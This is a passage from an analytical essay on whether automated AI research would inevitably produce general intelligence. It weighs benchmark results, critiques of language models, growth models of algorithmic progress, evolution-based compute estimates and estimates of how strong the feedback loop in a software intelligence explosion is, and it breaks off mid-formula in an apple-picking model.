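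If "any task" is literally true, the Workshop already has general intelligence, so the claim that it leads there is trivially true. Someone who wanted a single model that could do everything could order one. The inevitability argument therefore works for the Workshop, but only by assuming general intelligence, which is the hard part. The argument fails for the Optimiser, about which it assumes much less.

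### High peaks and easy mistakes

Today's leading models are much broader than the Optimiser, but less dependable than their best results suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, the models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

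The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. Four people independently answered each original without a calculator or other aids, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four answered its original correctly. On the final set of originals, people were right 90.8 percent of the time. The models also worked without tools and answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

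| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on the 16-answer measure. They could solve at least one question in essentially every family, so they rarely lacked a skill entirely. Kelly and colleagues contrast these lapses with AI-assisted advances on two famous mathematical problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

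About 73 percent of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with symbolic ones. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-answer score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. An automated AI researcher works mostly with text and code, so it could become very good at its job without overcoming this weakness.

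The exam makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a test group got wrong. Nearly all of the questions, however, were collected before 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison were released. People also weren't asked to answer each question 16 times. If a person had an independent 90.8 percent chance of being right each time, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be only about 21 percent. The true human figure could be much higher, since people may get most questions right every time and a few wrong often. The results therefore don't show that people are more reliable than the best models, but they do show that a model's hardest achievements are a poor guide to how it will do on easy work of another kind. Excellence at AI research wouldn't by itself establish general intelligence.

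### How narrow progress could spread

Progress in narrow capabilities could still lead to progress in broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimizing its benchmark scores, discovers how models can learn from far less data and keep updating their weights while in use.

Even the Optimiser might manage this, because a machine can score data efficiency by counting how many examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose the Optimiser finds a method that needs ten examples where current methods need ten thousand. A law firm that could never supply ten thousand examples of its own work could easily supply ten. A model using the method could learn the firm's habits as a new employee does, then learn another job. The pass-through would suddenly rise, and years of narrow progress could quickly turn into broad progress.

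This is the best reason to think that an automated researcher could begin with narrow skills and still produce general intelligence. But the Optimiser would search for a method that does well on the tasks it is scored on, and such a method might learn quickly on those tasks and slowly on others. A model that learned new board games from ten examples might still need thousands to learn how to handle an angry customer. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI research agents will be good at making steady, measurable gains but remain weaker at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. A narrow researcher could find such a breakthrough, but its skill at raising scores doesn't guarantee that it will.

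## Whether automated research could abandon a failing approach

People who make the inevitability argument say that general intelligence would follow regardless of the research path. They may mean that an automated researcher built from language models would do as well as one built any other way. Or they may mean that the automated researcher would find whatever approach leads to general intelligence, so it doesn't matter which one that is.

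The winning approach may be one that nobody can name today. The claim about the starting point is harder to defend, because an automated researcher gets its abilities and blind spots from the approach that produced it. If that approach is a bad one, the researcher must be able to abandon it for a better one to reach general intelligence.

### A faster route to a dead end

Most automated AI research in 2026 uses language models to improve language models. Much of this work consists of trying variations on known training techniques, building practice environments and checking whether scores go up. A computer can check most of the results, so language models could plausibly learn to do all of this work. But some people who expect this also think that language models, however refined, cannot become generally intelligent. If they are right, automation only brings the approach to its limit sooner.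 For example, if human researchers needed 20 years to reach that limit and automated ones needed two, the world would find out 18 years earlier that the approach doesn't work.

Critics disagree about what language models lack. Many name continual learning, because a model's weights stay fixed after training, while people keep learning on the job. People also need much less practice than AI systems. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, compares a Florida teenager, who logs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, with the software in Waymo's driverless cars, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

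Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks that AI needs better world models, which are internal models of how things work that let a system predict the results of its actions. While at Meta, he said that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text. A robot using one version of JEPA moved unfamiliar objects on command.

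Language models may already form world models of a kind, but the evidence is mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Other researchers trained models that predicted driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but found that the models' internal map was full of impossible routes.

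Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects general intelligence to come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple version of such an algorithm, and that language models use huge amounts of computing power and engineering to make up for lacking it. He guesses that if someone found the algorithm, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level abilities. He acknowledges that most AI safety researchers think this unlikely.

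### Whether language models could design their replacement

A designer can build something with an ability the designer lacks, as people did when they built aircraft. In the same way, a language model with fixed weights could propose a learning method in which the weights keep changing, write the code and try it on a small model. It would have to understand the problem well enough to work on it, but it wouldn't have to be a continual learner itself. Even a system that no one could call generally intelligent might help people find the missing idea.

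Byrnes doubts that language models would make the discovery. He expects them to help about as much as earlier research tools, such as search engines, have. If he is right, general intelligence could still arrive, but mostly through human work, and the existence of an automated researcher wouldn't guarantee it.

The critics could also be wrong about language models. Transformer finds little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might reach general intelligence with some innovation. He puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent. If a missing idea could be added to language models, nobody would have to abandon them.

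A deeper worry is that language models can only recombine what people already know. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares them to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. He doubts that language models alone can produce truly new ideas, and is trying to combine them with structured concepts that a system can revise after training.

### Originality in mathematics

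AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot be original. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. One could still call this recombination, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

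The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, is harder to describe that way. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that did so would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. OpenAI published the proof along with hundreds of other results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science alone.

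Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that checking a few places can reveal errors. The new code differed from the long code and the short code, which specialists already knew, and she called it "alien craziness".

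Moshkovitz wrote this on the night of the release, when almost no human understood any of the proofs. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it, and she still suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists. Specialists may later find connections to older work that she missed, but an expert on the problem didn't recognise the central construction. Clark had written in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. By October that claim was hard to defend, at least for mathematics.

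Testing a new way of learning is harder than checking a proof. The Unique Games proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A mathematical AI can therefore pursue an idea that no expert would support, because a computer will reject it with little computation if it is wrong. Khot had also stated exactly what had to be proved.

Nobody has written an equally exact statement of what a generally intelligent system has to do, and no program can inspect a learning method and certify that it will produce one. Researchers have to train models and test them. A radical method may do badly at first because nobody has spent years tuning it, as people have with the Transformer. Some abilities also take a long time to observe. To learn whether a model can keep learning through a year of office work, a researcher needs either a year or a faster test that gives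 the same answer.

New mathematics might make it easier for an automated researcher to abandon a failing approach. If AI could prove theorems that predicted how a learning method would behave in a large model, the researcher could reject most bad methods without training anything. Until such theorems exist, AI's original proofs show that it can come up with unfamiliar ideas, but not that it can tell which unfamiliar ideas about learning are good.

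### Growth spurts

If AI is much better at research whose results are cheap to test, it will improve some parts of model training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in tasks such as making finished models cheaper to run than in designing new architectures, because a new architecture is more expensive to test. They use a small model to show how uneven gains could produce a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that dies out.

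In the model, training depends on two processes, both necessary. A₁ and A₂ measure how efficiently each process uses compute, and AI helps to improve only A₂. The compute costs of the two processes add up, so overall efficiency A follows the equation

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ = A₂ = 1 at the start. Each process then uses one unit of compute, for a total of two, and A is 1/2. If AI improves A₂ while A₁ stays at 1, the results are as follows.

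| A₂ | Total compute cost | A | A compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 times |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 times |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 2 times |

Even an infinite improvement in A₂ can only double A, because the other process still costs one unit.

The pass-through from A₂ to A, the percentage gain in A from a 1 percent gain in A₂, is

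p = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂)

It starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.2 by the time A₂ reaches 4. The pass-through also changes as A₂ grows. A 1 percent rise in A₂ lowers p by (1 − p) percent. Overall efficiency has self-sustaining acceleration only if

a + b × c × p − (1 − p) > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of A₂ on the rate of its own improvement, *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of A on capabilities. With a very strong feedback loop, where *a* = 0.3 and *b* × *c* = 6, the left side starts at 0.3 + 3 − 0.5 = 2.8, so progress accelerates. When A₂ reaches 4, the left side is 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the acceleration is over. By then A has risen by only 60 percent. People inside the company might have taken the early months for the start of an intelligence explosion.

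A process can also have little room to improve. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels use half of the chip's capacity, better ones can at most double efficiency.

Progress resumes if anyone improves A₁. If people double A₁ every two years, then once A₂ is very large, A also doubles about every two years, and AI's work on A₂ no longer affects the pace much. So a growth spurt can end without the research ending, and the model by itself gives more reason to doubt that general intelligence will arrive quickly than to doubt that it will arrive at all. The model becomes an argument against eventual arrival if the neglected process is something like continual learning and neither people nor AI can work out how to do it.

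### How long the next big idea might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models cannot reach general intelligence, and asks how long an advance of similar size would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The Transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so he expects the next advance of that size to take another nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance on that scale would take another 16 years.

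Alexander adds that there is a 25 percent chance of waiting only three years for an advance like the Transformer, and five for one like deep learning. These numbers follow from a standard form of the rule. If *t* years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is

t / (t + x)

| Chance that the advance has arrived | As large as the Transformer (t = 9) | As large as deep learning (t = 16) |
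|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

The top row supports Alexander's main point that needing a new approach is no reason to assume general intelligence is far away. But the lower rows, which come from the same formula, show a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years even for the smaller advance.

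The formula's prediction also depends on which advances count as landmarks. Alexander's list includes an early neural network called the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and the models that reason before answering (2024). In 2009, someone counting from the perceptron would have expected to wait 42 years for the next landmark, but deep learning arrived the following year. Someone who thinks the reasoning models were as important as the Transformer would now expect a wait of two years. With so few cases, nobody can say how accurate the formula is for AI.

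Alexander thinks the actual wait will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI can now help them. He also expects a new approach to spread faster than the last one did. ChatGPT came out five years after the Transformer, and in his view companies spent most of that time scaling up, whereas they now have enormous data centres. This is a good argument if the new approach runs well on the chips that companies bought for the old one.

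A more basic problem for the inevitability argument is that the formula assumes another advance will come, since the chance of still waiting shrinks towards zero as *x* grows. The formula also covers advances of a certain size, which may not include the one that general intelligence needs. If two big ideas are missing, which Hassabis thinks possible, the wait could be considerably longer.

Alexander expects companies to avoid risky new approaches while scaling still works. If it stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then progress resumes from where it stopped. But companies may not notice that scaling has stopped working, because a language model's scores could keep rising on tasks that a program can grade while its ability to learn a new job hardly changed. An automated researcher that worked only to raise those scores would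 have no reason to abandon scaling. The existing proposals also might not include one that works.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that AI has had no paradigm shift since 2020. He considers the nearest candidate, letting models reason for longer before they answer, too small to qualify. So nobody has yet seen an AI company, let alone an automated one, abandon a profitable approach because it was leading nowhere.

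### The brain shows that a solution exists

A defender of the inevitability argument can reply that the human brain is a general intelligence, so at least one design works, whatever the limits of language models. The design must also be fairly compact, because the instructions for growing a brain fit in the genome. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts the human genome at 750 megabytes, smaller than many computer games.

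But researchers can know that a solution exists without being able to find it. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes counts dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. He notes that if any of these theories were correct and complete, a programmer could use it to write a simulation that did what the cortex does, and nobody has managed that.

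An automated researcher also could not try every possible genome. A 750-megabyte file contains 6 billion bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^6,000,000,000 possible files, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Any search has to rule out nearly all of them without testing them. Evolution did this by keeping small changes that helped animals survive and reproduce, so the natural last resort is to run evolution again on a computer.

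### What it would cost to run evolution again

Cotra estimated how much computation evolution used, as one of several guides to how much it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3 to about 30 percent a year. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the amount of computation in all nervous systems at any moment, she used nematodes, tiny worms with very simple nervous systems. About 10²¹ animals, each performing about 10⁴ operations a second, make 10²⁵ operations a second. Altogether,

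10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best chips of the time could perform between 1.4 and 2.1 trillion operations per joule of energy. Data centres also use energy for cooling and for idle chips, so 10¹² operations per joule is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, the operations needed to run evolution again would take about 10²⁹ joules.

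The world's total energy supply in 2025 was a little over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). At that rate,

10²⁹ / (6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 170 million years

of the whole world's energy, with nothing left over for heating, transport or food.

Better inputs change the estimate but don't make the project practical. If chips kept improving by 40 percent a year after 2024, the best would now perform about 4 trillion operations per joule, which would cut the time to about 40 million years. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* converts the solar energy that reaches the Earth into computation at the rates of a human brain and a human body, which gives upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations. With the round figure for chips, the lower of these limits would still take about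 33 million years.

The computation required could also be much higher. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only what happens inside the animals. A computer would also have to simulate their environment, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. Sempere doesn't know how detailed this environment would need to be. A world like the video game Minecraft would add very little to the total, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere could require many orders of magnitude more computation. Even a perfect simulation might not produce an intelligent species, since evolution on Earth may have been lucky.

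Cotra thinks engineers could produce intelligence much more efficiently than evolution did. Natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence because clever animals often die by accident. Engineers could design artificial environments that test directly for the abilities they want. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ operations in training, fewer than Cotra estimates evolution performed in a single second. Yet it was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. Cotra estimated a chance of about 10 percent that transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than evolution used.

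So if general intelligence is guaranteed, it is because research would find short cuts, not because brute force would eventually work. Even with all of the world's energy, the project would have to become 1.7 million times as efficient to finish within a century. Gains of this size are possible. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, and two such gains would multiply to 490,000. But GPT-2 already worked when people began reducing the compute it needed, so they could check each new method against its results. An automated researcher trying to speed up evolution would have no working general intelligence for comparison. It would have to judge from simple simulated animals whether a short cut had removed something that intelligence needs.

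## Diminishing returns and the strength of the feedback loop

An automated researcher would probably find the easiest short cuts first. How soon it reached general intelligence would then depend on how quickly the remaining improvements got harder to find, and on how much each improvement helped it find the next. Economists describe this trade-off with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

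dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, the number of human or artificial researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52 percent.

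The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. If β is 0, a fixed staff raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same amount to A every year, so its percentage growth slows.

Full automation links L to A. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and methods for running models improve as fast as methods for training them. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

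dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β. AI-driven progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

The same ratio, r, describes research by people, so researchers can estimate it from history. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes a field's algorithms four times as efficient.

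### How long a thousandfold gain takes

Nobody knows how much more efficient algorithms would have to become for general intelligence, so take a thousandfold gain as an example. Let λ be 1, and let A start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, a year. If this rate held, A would triple every year. With fixed labour, the time to a thousandfold gain is

t = (1000^β − 1) / (β × ln 3)

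If labour is proportional to A, β − 1 replaces β in both places. When β is 1, the time is instead ln 1000 / ln 3.

| β | r | Time with fixed labour | Time with labour proportional to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 56 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 909 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 455,000 years | 909 years |

Feedback from automation greatly shortens the wait even when r is only 0.5. In the fastest case, the equation breaks down about three weeks after A reaches 1,000, when A becomes infinite.

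If A has no ceiling and the effort continues, diminishing returns alone don't refute the claim that general intelligence will arrive eventually. But 455,000 years is longer than our species has existed, and hardly anyone who calls general intelligence inevitable has a wait that long in mind.

A company could also keep up the pace by hiring. If β is 1 and the staff triples every year, efficiency triples every year too, and the thousandfold gain again takes 6.3 years. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 729,000 after six years, so at some point AI has to supply the added research labor instead, just to keep progress steady.

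### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but the estimate can include gains that came from something other than research. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted statistical models to five fields of software and concluded that this simple method probably overstates the returns in computer chess substantially.

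| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. The median estimates for the other fields are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes slowing progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call their conclusions tentative, partly because the results depend on their starting assumptions.

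*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from Forethought, compared the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models, whose training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, but that was partly due to cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for both kinds of efficiency. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

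This method measures research effort only by the number of researchers, although they also had more chips every year. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses data from an AI laboratory where efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year and staff at about 0.85. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of roughly 1.3, but counting computing power as a separate input cuts the returns by a factor of about three, to below 1.

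In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) began with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and tried to correct for these problems one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training (× 1.45) | 4 |
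| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final figure is just above the threshold, and it depends heavily on the first adjustment. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 for that adjustment, which would make the final r about 1.0, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, which would make it about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI, so their r isn't directly comparable with an estimate for training efficiency alone.

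They therefore drew values at random, on a logarithmic scale, from a wide range of 0.4 to 3.6. About 58 percent of the draws fall above 1. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, while computing power stayed constant. At least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fitted into one year in about 60 percent of their simulations, and at least ten years did in about 20 percent.

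Much of this speed comes from the initial jump. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone makes overall progress four times as fast, before any feedback. With a jump that large, the 60 percent result could hold even if the feedback loop were fairly weak. Their guesses about the jump came mostly from surveys of researchers, and they admit that earlier AI systems might already have found the easy improvements before the jump.

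### How far software could improve

If software efficiency has a ceiling, slow progress might never reach the target. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first complete AI researcher, so software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient. That would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

The first part of the estimate comes from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person has used about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. The estimate assumes that the first complete AI researcher would take 10²⁸ operations to train, so people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as that AI. To allow for uncertainty, the estimate puts this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

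They then guessed how far a learning system could surpass people. For example, a person's brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Language models train best with far more data for their size, so a brain that could learn for thousands of years might use its computation much better. They put this gain at a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material, learning rules that biology can't use and other improvements brought the total gain over people to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains might overlap.

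These numbers are mostly guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* found no historical gain larger than a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. In the paper's online discussion, a commenter who is evidently one of its authors accepts that the ceiling is much more uncertain than the simulations allow, which would also make very dramatic explosions more likely.

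In the simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Progress slows from then on, with most of the improvement still to come.

The comparison with the brain supports the inevitability argument. People acquire general intelligence with about 10²⁴ operations, and chips can perform far more, so the ceiling on all possible software is unlikely to be too low for general intelligence. But a particular approach could have a lower ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best use of the same chips. Missing training data or a flaw in the first system could stop progress before it reached even that ceiling.

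A fixed supply of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. They base this example on evidence that recent algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. But researchers may have looked for such improvements because their computing power kept growing. With a fixed supply, they might find methods that make better use of small runs.

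### The 15 percent threshold

To test whether today's feedback could sustain an acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues combined three quantities:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. They set the returns to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research more than about 15 percent more productive.

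They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

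With these numbers, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. Each improvement leads to further improvements 56 percent as large, those lead to others 31 percent as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. Such a loop more than doubles the long-run benefit of extra staff or chips, but it can't keep progress accelerating without them.

All the inputs are weak.

| Input | Value | Problem |
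|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 3 times a year | The estimate dates from 2024 and covers only pre-training; estimates for all of training go up to 10 times |
| Growth in research effort | 3 times a year | Outsiders don't know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | It assumes that better algorithms help as much as more training compute, at every scale |
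| Effect of capability on research effort | 9 percent a point | It relies on engineers' own reports and treats their gains as gains in the whole of research |

Changing one of these inputs can reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold each year while research effort triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows faster and efficiency doesn't, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

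Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think the effect of each point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points may not show such a change. If the last eight points had produced the entire fourfold gain, each would have added 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. The calculation also leaves out loops through the wider economy, in which better AI earns money for more chips and data.

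Even an accurate measurement would describe the loop only at today's level of capability. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion in the strict sense, because the loop may later strengthen or weaken. He also points out that each cycle of research and training takes time. If a cycle can never take less than some minimum, such as a day, capability stays finite on every date, however large the gain per cycle. This is a strong argument against an explosion in the strict sense, but general intelligence doesn't require one.

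### The case for a weak loop

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that steady growth required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If AI is like these industries, a company that stops adding researchers should expect its progress to slow.

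The finding shows that β is above zero, but self-sustaining acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ. Automated AI research also differs from these industries because a better AI model can help develop its successor, which a better variety of wheat cannot do. Historical evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with accelerating AI progress, though it does show that the feedback must overcome substantial diminishing returns.

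In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad adds that large increases in computing power have often brought modest improvements in performance. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in playing strength. If intelligence follows the same pattern, each doubling of a system's resources could make it only slightly smarter.

Ord explains why such comparisons depend on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating means its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence. Thorstad's argument is more convincing if one looks only at how much a gain in ability helps with the next round of research. That effect could be small even when a program's odds of winning grow very quickly.

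Lambert calls the slower progress he expects "lossy" self-improvement. He thinks adding agents and computing power brings more repetition. Agents can improve a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with better scores also may not be more useful to people. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

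In the growth equation, wasted parallel effort means a low λ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 1, the thousandfold gain in the earlier example takes 162 years instead of 6.3, even with labour proportional to A. Most predictions that general intelligence will arrive soon would then be wrong. But we can't infer from repetition among today's agents how a complete AI researcher would divide its work, since such a system would have to be able to coordinate a large research programme.

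Lambert's forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential is also less pessimistic than it sounds, depending on how progress is measured. The Epoch index rises by about the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, so linear growth on the index means exponential growth in effective compute. If algorithms supplied all of that growth at the example's initial pace, the thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years. If A itself grew linearly from the same initial pace, the gain would take 909 years.

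In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive results quickly run into diminishing returns, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

His gap is much larger than the one between 9 and 15 percent, but different estimates of how much AI helps researchers could produce it. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With these figures in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, each point on the index is worth only 2 to 4 percent, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

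Naam still expects extremely rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, replies in his introduction that the dispute may matter little in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, with or without an intelligence explosion. If Smith is right, general intelligence doesn't need a self-sustaining loop, because people can keep supplying the staff and chips that a weak loop requires.

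### Low and high apples

A more basic criticism of the growth equation is that it treats all improvements as interchangeable. Two algorithms can be equally efficient although one team has tried all the easy ideas and the other has made a few difficult discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while a robot is cheaper but reaches only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

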